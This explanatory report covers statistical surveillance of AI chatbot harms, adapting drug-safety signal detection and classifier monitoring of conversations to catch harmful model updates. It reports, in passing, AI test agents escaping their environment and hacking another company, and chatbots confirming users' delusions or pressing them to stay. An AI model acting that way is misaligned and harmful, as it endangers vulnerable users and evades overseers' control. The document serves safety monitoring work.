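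SB 53's reporting rules have already failed to cover events much closer to what the law's drafters had in mind. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, but the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Other developers then quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). OpenAI's disclosure gave them a reason to search their records, and a wider reporting duty might have prompted that search earlier.

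Matias and Zhang think the new laws will also miss harms from smaller models, because the laws apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. When people run a downloadable model on their own machines, its developer can't see what goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain. They also call for common standards for what an incident report contains.

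In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing. Its proposed definition of a serious incident concerns models that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover a repeat of the summer's break-ins, but not a chatbot update that doubled the number of suicides. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

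## How is a real signal told apart from noise in the reports?

By 1998 the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions held nearly two million reports, and about 35,000 more arrived every three months. A panel of experts had been searching it for new signals, which Bate and colleagues called a daunting task at that volume. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) proposed that a computer pick out unusual combinations of drug and reaction for the experts to assess. Drug regulators now do this routinely. An AI company that collected reports from hundreds of millions of users would need a similar method, and the calculations are simple enough to adopt.

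### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality means a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. To measure it, an analyst sorts the reports into a two-by-two table. In this invented example, a company has 1,500 reports about the new version of its chatbot and 18,000 about older versions.

| | Delusions | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
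| New version | a = 12 | b = 1,488 | 1,500 |
| Older versions | c = 30 | d = 17,970 | 18,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the new version's reports that concern delusions, divided by the same share for the older versions:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (12/1,500) / (30/18,000) = 4.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares delusion reports with the other reports instead of with the total:

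ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (12/1,488) / (30/17,970) ≈ 4.83

The two ratios are almost equal when the harm makes up a small part of all reports, as it does here. The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017).

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set three minimum criteria for a signal: three cases, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared value of 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the version and the harm were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of at least 4 just under 5% of the time. The delusion reports in the example easily meet all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 26.

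Another common rule uses a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the counts. The European Medicines Agency has used a rule that requires at least three reports and a PRR interval whose lower end is above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 9.4.

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably due to the patient's illness. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions shows that the method detects real harms, but it doesn't measure how many the method missed.

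Testing how well a method tells real signals from noise requires a list of known harms and the dates regulators confirmed them, so that researchers can run the method only on earlier reports. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) compiled such a list for European medicines in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, with 110,823 pairs of drug and reaction. They note that current methods still produce a substantial proportion of false alerts. Too few faults have been documented in AI updates for this kind of test, so a company would at first have to choose its thresholds largely by guesswork.

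A low threshold produces more alerts than staff can investigate, while a high one delays the discovery of real harms. To reduce false alerts, the European Medicines Agency prefers to require more reports rather than a higher ratio. It reasons that reporting ratios tend to rise with the actual increase in risk, so requiring a high ratio will miss moderate increases. This matters for a harm like suicide, which has a substantial background rate. If an update raised suicides among users by half and nothing else about the reports changed, the PRR would be about 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2 regardless of the number of deaths.

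A PRR of 4.8 also doesn't mean that the new version is 4.8 times as dangerous. Suppose a news story about the new version tripled its delusion reports from 4 to 12. Without the story, 4 of 1,492 reports would have been about delusions. The PRR would have been about 1.6 and chi-squared about 0.8, so nobody would have looked further.

The confidence interval doesn't protect against this mistake, because it allows for chance but not for a change in people's willingness to report. It runs from 2.5 to 9.4, which excludes the undistorted ratio of 1.6. If the ratio is high, the company should read the 12 reports, check when each delusion began and see whether the chatbot behaved similarly in the transcripts. Even then, it would need other evidence to show that the update was the cause.

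### Why small counts need shrinkage

The ratio of observed to expected reports is least reliable when there are very few reports. Dame, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions*, compare one report where 0.001 were expected with 100 reports where 0.1 were expected. Both ratios are 1,000, but one stray report could explain the first, whereas 100 stray reports are very unlikely. A database with thousands of combinations will contain many single reports of this kind, and ranking combinations by their raw ratios would put them at the top.

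Shrinkage pulls a ratio towards 1, and pulls harder when there are fewer reports. A widely used version is the information component, which Bate and colleagues introduced in 1998. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a statistical program, gives the modern formula:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The expected number is the number of reports about the product times the number of reports of the harm, divided by the total number of reports. For the invented chatbot, it is 1,500 × 42 / 19,500, or about 3.23. On this scale, 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many.

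| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 168 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 3.23 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Adding half a report to each number reduces the ratio for the single report from 1,000 to 3 but hardly changes the chatbot's ratio. The chatbot's raw ratio is 3.7 here instead of 4.8 because the expected number includes the new version's own reports. Analysts usually investigate if the lower end of a 95% interval around the IC is above 0. For the chatbot, the lower end is about 0.8, which corresponds to 1.8 times the expected number. With only one or two reports, the lower end can't be above 0.

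William DuMouchel, a statistician, proposed a more elaborate method in 1999, the gamma-Poisson shrinker. It estimates from the database itself how much to shrink each ratio. The method treats the true ratios for all the combinations as draws from a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. If there were just one such curve, with parameters α and β, the shrunken estimate would be:

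(α + observed) / (β + expected)

α and β work like imaginary reports added to the real ones. The information component always adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts, whereas DuMouchel's method uses the values that best fit the whole database. If most combinations have ratios close to 1, a combination needs many reports before its estimated ratio can reach 1,000. With two curves, the method calculates an estimate from each and weights the estimates by how well each curve explains the count.

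This works well for a drug database with many thousands of combinations. An AI company tracking 20 kinds of harm across 10 versions would have only 200 combinations, many with zero reports. The fixed half-report is probably the safer choice until the company has more data.

Shrinkage can hide a real harm that has been reported only once. The European Medicines Agency therefore keeps a list of "designated medical events", serious conditions that medicines often cause, and its staff give these special attention whatever the ratios are. AI reporting would need a similar list. If somebody credibly reports that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, an investigator should read the conversation that day, without waiting for more reports.

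### Checking the numbers every week

A company monitoring a new version will want to check the reports every week, or even every hour, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% risk of a false alarm when used once, repeating it at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 19%. With fifty checks, the risk is about 32%. A company that keeps checking until a result looks significant will eventually wrongly flag many harmless updates.

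Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that draws on electronic health records, uses them to check new vaccines every week. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) explains MaxSPRT, the test behind this system.

Let μ be the number of cases expected if the product adds no risk, and c the number actually seen. The test compares how likely c cases would be under two assumptions: that the product adds no risk, or that it multiplies the risk by some number R. If cases follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the logarithm of the ratio of these likelihoods is:

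(1 − R)μ + c ln R

Nobody knows R in advance, so the test uses the value that fits the data best, which is c/μ. Substituting it gives Kulldorff's statistic:

(μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

The statistic applies only when c is larger than μ, because the test detects only increases. For 7 cases when 2 were expected, the statistic is (2 − 7) + 7 × ln 3.5, or about 3.77.

Whether 3.77 counts as a signal depends on how long the company plans to keep watching. It has to choose an end point, T, which is the expected number of cases at which monitoring will stop. A longer watch gives chance more opportunities, so it needs a higher threshold. The company can also decide beforehand to ignore the statistic until there is a minimum number of cases. These thresholds keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%:

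| Expected cases at the end of monitoring (T) | Threshold if one case can trigger a signal | Threshold if at least four cases are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.47 | 2.92 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 3.18 |
| 30 | 3.72 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.77 | 3.39 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Seven observed cases against two expected are a signal if T is 30. If T is 40, they fall just short, because the statistic is 3.769 and the exact threshold is 3.775. If the product added no risk, the probability of seven or more cases in a single test planned in advance would be only about one in 220. The result is borderline here because the test has been running continuously.

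Waiting for a few cases before signaling often speeds up detection. The test no longer uses up part of its 5% false-alarm allowance on one or two early cases, so it can use a lower threshold later. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that, with T at 20 and a product that doubles the risk, a six-case minimum raises the chance of detection from 92% to 95%. The average signal also comes slightly earlier, when the expected number of cases is 6.6 instead of 7.0. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases.

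Since the risk has doubled, about 13 cases will have occurred by then, about 6.6 of them excess. A one-off test needs about 12 excess cases to detect a doubling, even when the company knows the old rate precisely. The comparison slightly favors the sequential test, because that test checks only for increases, but stopping early still saves lives when the danger is large.

The company has to set the rules before it starts monitoring. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the threshold depends on the number of looks planned and the amount of data expected at each. A company that extends its monitoring because the numbers look worrying, or lowers the threshold after seeing them, loses the 5% guarantee.

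These tests also assume that old data won't change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". Reports of AI harms would often violate it, because a family may report a death three months late, or staff may later find that two reports describe the same person.

The background rate can change too. Before the Vaccine Safety Datalink began its weekly checks, its researchers tested the method on older vaccines whose risks they already knew. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis appeared to cause fewer seizures than its acellular replacement, the reverse of what trials had found. Recorded seizure rates had risen strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Similarly, a company that had just made its report form easier to find could wrongly attribute a rise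 in reports to the newest version of its model.

### When nobody knows the expected number

MaxSPRT works best with complete records. For example, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* tested monthly whether illnesses after vaccination exceeded their background rates. Voluntary reports are harder to use because most cases go unreported. Seven reports might represent 10 cases or 100, so comparing the number of reports with two expected cases could badly understate the danger.

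One solution is to compare products whose users and doctors probably report in similar ways. This was informative in the case of cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin that Bayer sold in the United States as Baycol. All statins can occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle breaks down and releases its contents into the blood, sometimes fatally damaging the kidneys. A report of one such death therefore didn't show that cerivastatin was worse than other statins.

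In a 2002 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Judy Staffa and two colleagues at the FDA compared reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis with the number of prescriptions for each statin. Cerivastatin had 31 reported deaths in the United States and fewer than 10 million prescriptions.

| Statin | Reported deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 0.19 |
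| Simvastatin | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 0 |

None of these is a true death rate, because doctors don't report every death. But if they report about the same share for each statin, under-reporting cancels out of the comparison. Cerivastatin's rate was over 16 times lovastatin's, the next highest. For reporting habits alone to explain that, doctors would have had to report every death after cerivastatin and only about 6% of the deaths after lovastatin. That is hard to believe for such similar drugs.

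Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. Twelve of the 31 patients had also been taking gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, which raises cerivastatin levels in the blood. The comparison correctly identified the dangerous product, but it couldn't show how much of the danger came from cerivastatin alone and how much from the combination. A chatbot version could similarly be dangerous mainly when memory is on, or when a user has chosen a particular personality.

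The gap between the statins was unusually large. If one chatbot had 1.5 times as many reported suicides per million conversations as another, a modest difference in how often suicides are reported could explain the whole gap. Chatbots also differ more in their users than statins do. An app that offers romantic companions and an assistant for programmers would probably have very different suicide rates even if both ran on the same model. Two versions of one company's product have much more similar users.

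### Testing who reports more than their share

Before Jessica Dai led the proposal for aggregated individual reporting, she, Gradu and colleagues worked out how to test such comparisons while reports are still arriving (*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, 2025). They look for groups of people who suffer more harm from a product than others do. For each group, they test whether its share of the reports is more than β times its share of all users.

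Inferring harm from reports requires an assumption about reporting, here that a group's ratio of reports to people actually harmed is at most b times the ratio for all users. If the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users, its risk of harm must be at least β/b times the average. For example, a group that makes up 10% of users and files 17.5% of the reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If its ratio of reports to people harmed is at most 1.25 times the overall ratio, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

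The reports themselves can't reveal b. Somebody has to estimate it from other evidence or choose a cautious value.

One of the tests in the paper works like a series of bets against the claim that the group is not over-represented. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. If p is the group's share of users and λ is the size of the bet, each new report multiplies the gambler's money by:

- 1 + λ(1 − βp) if the report comes from the group
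- 1 − λβp if it comes from anybody else

If p is 10%, β is 2 and λ is 1, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group files 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. But if the group files half the reports, a typical pair of reports multiplies the money by 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, and the gambler reaches $20 after about 17 reports.

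A gambler whose bets are fair, or worse than fair, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. The administrator can check after every report and doesn't have to choose an end date, which makes this test more convenient than MaxSPRT for a product with no planned end. The test adjusts the size of its bets based on earlier reports. To test several groups at once, the administrator multiplies the $20 threshold by the number of groups.

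Dai and colleagues ran the test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2 and accepted a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, so the gambler had to reach $290. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β at 3, it would have flagged the men on 5 April, after 80 reports.

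The test might have given useful early warning, since the studies confirming that young men were most at risk came later. But the researchers ran it in hindsight and already knew to look for myocarditis. They argue that a real administrator could have chosen to look for myocarditis because doctors had begun to describe cases in early 2021. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine, by multiplying the share for each age by the share for each sex. The order of the reports also affected how soon the test flagged a group. When the researchers shuffled the reports at random 100 times, the test flagged a group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the runs.

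Not knowing which harm to look for would be less of an obstacle than it seems. If the administrator had watched for 500 kinds of harm in all 29 groups, the gambler would have needed $145,000 instead of $290. Because the gambler's money grows by multiplication, reaching that amount would take only about twice as many reports. Choosing the 500 kinds is harder, because the administrator can't count reports in a category that nobody has thought of.

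Caution about reporting habits delays detection more. Dai and colleagues also used real lending records to simulate complaints from people who had been refused a mortgage. In one simulation, where applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints before its first alarm with β at 1.2, and 16,425 with β at 1.8.

### Treating model versions as groups

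The same test could compare model versions instead of groups of people. The "group" would be all conversations with the new version, and p would be their share of all conversations. If the new version handled 10% of conversations but accounted for 30% of the delusion reports, the gambler's money would soon grow.

This test would require information that AI reporting systems mostly lack. Each report has to include enough detail for the company to identify the model version. The company also has to know each version's daily share of conversations, because the share changes during a rollout. If the new version handles 1% of conversations on Monday and 50% on Friday, the test should use 1% for a report about a Monday conversation, even if the report arrives on Friday. An outside body could run the test only if the company disclosed these shares.

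As in a staged rollout, the company should assign users to versions at random. It also helps if users don't know which version they have, because knowing could make them report problems more readily for one version than the other.

The number of reports the test needs depends heavily on how much the company trusts its assumption about reporting. An update that doubles the rate of a harm and handles 10% of conversations should receive about 18% of the reports of that harm. If the company is sure that people report both versions equally readily, it can set β at 1, and the test needs about 100 reports to raise an alarm with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the company wants to allow for people reporting the new version 1.5 times as readily, it has to set β at 1.5, and the test needs about 800 reports.

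A wider rollout can make the problem worse. If the same update handled half of all conversations, it would receive two thirds of the reports, only 1.33 times its share of conversations. A test with β set to 1.5 would never raise the alarm, however many reports arrived. Once everybody has the new version, it handles all the conversations and receives all the reports, so no comparison is possible. Keeping a holdback group on the old version would avoid this.

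Slow harms are harder to assign to a single version. A delusion that develops over two months might span four versions. The company could assign the report to the version in use during the first worrying conversation, but an earlier version may have contributed. It could also count the report against all four, but that would make a harmful version harder to distinguish from the harmless ones before and after it.

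### What distorts the reports

Publicity distorts a comparison between versions least when it affects them equally. A documentary about chatbots and delusions might double the delusion reports about both the new version and the old one, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. But in practice, most reports about old versions date from before the documentary, so the company would be comparing a period when people were worried about delusions with one when they weren't. It should instead compare reports about conversations from the same weeks, which is possible only while both versions are in use.

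Reports can also rise because a product is new. The European Medicines Agency warns that this can happen when a medicine first goes on sale, simply because more people are taking it. Chatbot users may also look for faults after the company announces an update, especially if they liked the old version. A company could check for this by tracking complaints that the update couldn't plausibly affect, such as billing problems. If those rise by as much as the delusion reports, the update is probably not the cause.

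A common complaint can mask a rare one. In the example with a PRR of 4.8, suppose the new version also forgets what users told it, and 6,000 people report this. The 12 delusion reports are now among 7,500 reports instead of 1,500, so the PRR falls to 0.96 and the signal disappears, even though nothing about the delusions has changed. This could easily happen with an AI update, because a training change that makes a model more flattering might be released alongside a software bug that annoys many more users.

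Reports about older versions can also mask a signal. If one of those versions had caused a scandal that drew 300 extra delusion reports, the new version's PRR would fall to about 0.44. The company could remove the scandal's reports and recalculate the ratio, but it would have to justify its choice of which reports to remove.

An improvement can produce the opposite error, a false sign of danger. Suppose a version has 5 delusion reports among 3,000, the same share as the older versions, so its PRR is 1. If the company fixes a bug and 2,000 of the other complaints disappear, the 5 delusion reports are among 1,000 and the PRR rises to 3, even though the product has improved.

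Counting reports per million conversations avoids both masking and this kind of false alarm, because complaints about other faults don't affect the rate. But general publicity distorts this rate more than it distorts the PRR. If every kind of report doubles, the rate of delusion reports doubles too, while the PRR stays the same. An AI company can calculate both and investigate when they give conflicting results, but an outside body without the conversation counts can calculate only the PRR.

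Duplicates matter most when there are few reports. If three people report the same death, that single case would meet the three-case minimum. In the original example, if the 12 delusion reports came from only 7 people, the PRR would be 2.8 instead of 4.8. Drug regulators look for duplicates by comparing age, sex, dates and symptoms. An AI company could match accounts or conversation identifiers, which should be more reliable unless the reports came from relatives who didn't have them.

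An organised campaign is harder to deal with, because its reports come from different people and some may be true. Users who miss an old version might agree on a forum to report its replacement for causing distress, or a law firm might advertise for clients. Signs of a campaign include identical wording and a sudden burst of reports that mention no particular conversation. The company can check whether each account had a conversation like the one described, which a regulator usually can't. The company shouldn't discard reports just because somebody organised them, since a support group for bereaved families might be the first to bring real cases together. It also has a motive to dismiss its critics as a campaign, so it would help if an outsider could review the reports it excluded.

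Many versions will be replaced before they gather any reports. Suppose a chatbot normally receives 10 delusion reports a week, and the company gives a new version to 1% of users for two weeks before replacing it. The expected number of reports is 0.2. Even if the version triples the harm, that rises only to 0.6, with a 55% chance of no reports and about a 2% chance of three or more. If the same version went to everybody, there would be about 60 reports instead of the usual 20, an increase large enough to notice without a sophisticated test.

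The company can pool versions to get larger counts, but this makes a single bad version harder to detect. If one of five equally used versions triples a harm and the others are normal, the pooled rate is only 1.4 times the usual one. It works better to group versions by what they share, such as all those trained with the same reward signal. If the reward signal is the cause, every version in that group should show the increase. The company should also keep accepting reports about withdrawn versions, because someone whose delusion began while using a version that was available for only two weeks may not see a doctor until long after it was withdrawn.

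## What can a lab detect in its own traffic?

A drug maker usually learns that a patient fell ill only if somebody reports it. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has a record of most conversations, so it can search them for harm without waiting for a complaint. This is called active surveillance, and it can cover people who would never file a report, such as a user who is pleased that a chatbot has confirmed their delusion. But staff can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, so other AI models do most of the reading. For a rare harm, those models' false alarms can outnumber the real cases by a hundred to one.

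### From conversations to a rate

Staff first define what they are looking for, with examples of what does and doesn't count. They then take a random sample of conversations with each version of the AI model and use a second language model as a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to grade each conversation against the definition. People check some of the grades to see how often the classifier is wrong. The lab can then compare how often conversations meet the definition in each version.

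OpenAI has estimated how often its recent models show 19 kinds of bad behaviour, using about 200,000 or more real conversations per model (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). A sample of that size works well for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, because it should contain about 200 examples. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the sample should contain about two. An update that doubled the rate would raise the expected number to four, but a sample could easily contain four by chance even if the rate hadn't changed.

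Grading every conversation with a large model would find more cases, but it takes a lot of computing. A lab can use less computing by running a small classifier on every conversation and passing only the suspicious ones to a larger model.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users might be in serious distress. The table gives its figures, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

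| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts | 65% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to MyJoyOnline, so the shares correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people are in both groups.

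The first two columns of figures describe users. ChatGPT did not necessarily harm any of them, since psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every large population and the chatbot may have answered well. The last column describes the model, comparing replies from the 15 August version of GPT-5 with replies from a later update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the update's release date as 3 October.

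The number of bad replies, like the number of user reports, can rise just because more people in distress are using the chatbot, so a company has to look at the share of replies that are bad. It should still track distress, because an update could make users worse even if a grader would not mark any single reply as bad. If the company assigns users to versions at random, a higher share of users in distress on the new version is itself a warning. Distress is also far more common than death, so it takes fewer users to detect a change. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, about 2.4 million users in each group would be enough to detect a 10% relative rise in the 0.07% figure, if the classifier made no mistakes.

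OpenAI published how much its rates of bad replies fell but not the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how many bad replies remained. For replies about suicide, it measured the fall while adding other safeguards as well as the new model, so the update may not account for the whole fall.

The size of the improvement also depended on the measure. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader found that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. The share of unacceptable replies therefore fell by 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm.

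The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of their judgments. If two clinicians each approved half the replies, they would agree half the time by chance. A company can't expect its classifier to be more consistent than the people it learns from. Disagreement among reviewers matters less when comparing versions, as long as the same reviewers grade both without knowing which is which.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly and that later measurements might not be directly comparable, because its definitions and tools keep changing. It has since published little to compare them with. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better results on internal tests but no new estimate of how many users are in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the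 2025 shares still held, at least 700,000 people a week would show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

The fall may not have lasted for every kind of bad reply. In OpenAI's later study of replaying conversations, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions more often in real use than GPT-5.2 did, although that study used different definitions.

An outside evaluation by Transluce, which tests AI systems, gives some support to the general trend. The evaluation, published in August 2026, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes struggled when the user presented suicide as creative writing or role-play. Those conversations would probably be difficult for a classifier too, because it has to determine whether the user shares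 the character's despair.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies disempowering conversations, a broader category than mental health crises. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. An AI model can rarely detect actual disempowerment from a single conversation, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it.

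Researchers started with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment, and on warning signs such as vulnerability and emotional attachment. It also described what happened in the relevant conversations. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading the conversations.

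| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action they regretted or that wasn't their own | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |

In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean 76,000 conversations. In the summaries, Claude told users that imagined persecution was "CONFIRMED" and treated their claims to be prophets as fact. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Others sent a partner messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it.

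The second and third figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets an action may never return to tell Claude. The first figure depends on where the grader separates "moderate" from "severe". Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated every severe case as moderate would still meet it. The screening model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

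The classifier sometimes got the roles backwards. The researchers wanted to find users who treated Claude as their master, but the classifier also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of traffic, so an average across all traffic would dilute an update's effect on lonely or distressed people. A company would do better to compare versions within each subject.

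### Looking for risky behaviour instead of harm

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose measuring risk without assessing the user's state of mind. They argue that the same affectionate reply may be harmless to one person and feed another's dependence, so they look for eight things a chatbot might write that could plausibly contribute to harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to be like a person in having consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises always to agree, or helps to invade somebody's privacy.

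They trained their classifiers on 47,062 replies, most of which came from prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. AI models labelled the replies, and one person checked a selection of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. In the best detector, a simple statistical model picked out replies that might contain one of the behaviours, and a large language model then judged only those.

On replies that a person had labelled, this detector averaged 86% precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and 76% recall (the share of real examples it found) over the eight behaviours. On WildChat, the public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the first stage cut the number of judgments by the large model by 97.1%. This makes it much more practical to monitor all of a company's traffic.

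The researchers also ran the detector on 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion. Once one of the behaviours appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next reply. This range excludes one behaviour that was too rare to measure. A run of flags may therefore be a better warning than a single flag. They haven't shown that such runs predict harm to the user, which would require following people over time.

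The detectors agreed less when the conversations differed from the training data. In excerpts from the companion app Replika, the language model working alone flagged more than a quarter of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of the flagged replies contained role-play directions, such as an action between asterisks. It is debatable whether these count as claims to have a body, but if an update made a chatbot more playful, its flag rate might rise sharply and suggest a change in safety even though nobody was worse off.

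### Why most flags are false

A precision of 86% would fall if the behaviour became rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, because so many more people are healthy.

Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations and one in every 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 1,000. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 100,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is harmful.

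If an update doubles the number of harmful conversations, the classifier flags another 900, which raises the total number of flags by less than 1%. But if the new version's style leads the classifier to wrongly flag 0.101% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, that adds 1,000 flags.

| | True flags | False flags | Total | Total after a second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | 100,000 | 100,900 | 1,810 |
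| Harm doubles | 1,800 | 100,000 | 101,800 | 2,620 |
| False-positive rate rises by 1% of its value | 900 | 101,000 | 101,900 | 1,820 |

The classifier's drift would raise the total number of flags slightly more than a doubling of the harm would. More data would not solve this problem, because with ten times as many conversations, random variation would matter less but the doubling would still add only 9,000 flags and the drift 10,000.

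The same arithmetic applies to published estimates. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 0.1% of messages, ten times that share, so OpenAI must have used a much more specific method or corrected for its errors. It did not publish the error rates, which makes the estimate hard to check.

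### Making the flags informative

A company can reduce drift by grading both model versions with the same classifier program, instructions and threshold. If it improves the classifier between two updates, it can't tell whether a change in the results came from the model or the classifier. If it wants to adopt a better classifier, it can use it to regrade the old conversations, provided it still has them.

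Sharma and colleagues wanted to look for trends over time, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and graded them all by the same method. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

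The researchers don't blame the new models for the rise. It took several months, whereas a fault in a model should appear as soon as people start using it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. And if better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have rated conversations to complain about mistakes, so emotional conversations would make up more of the sample. A frozen classifier can't correct for these changes in users' behavior. To do that, the company has to compare the old and new models over the same days, with users randomly assigned to each.

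Even then, the classifier may make more mistakes on one version's style than on the other's, so the company needs a second review of the flagged conversations. Suppose a slower but better model keeps 90% of the true flags and rejects 99% of the false ones. For the old version, this leaves 810 true flags and 1,000 false ones. If the harm doubles, the total now rises by 45%, while the drift adds only ten flags (last column of the table).

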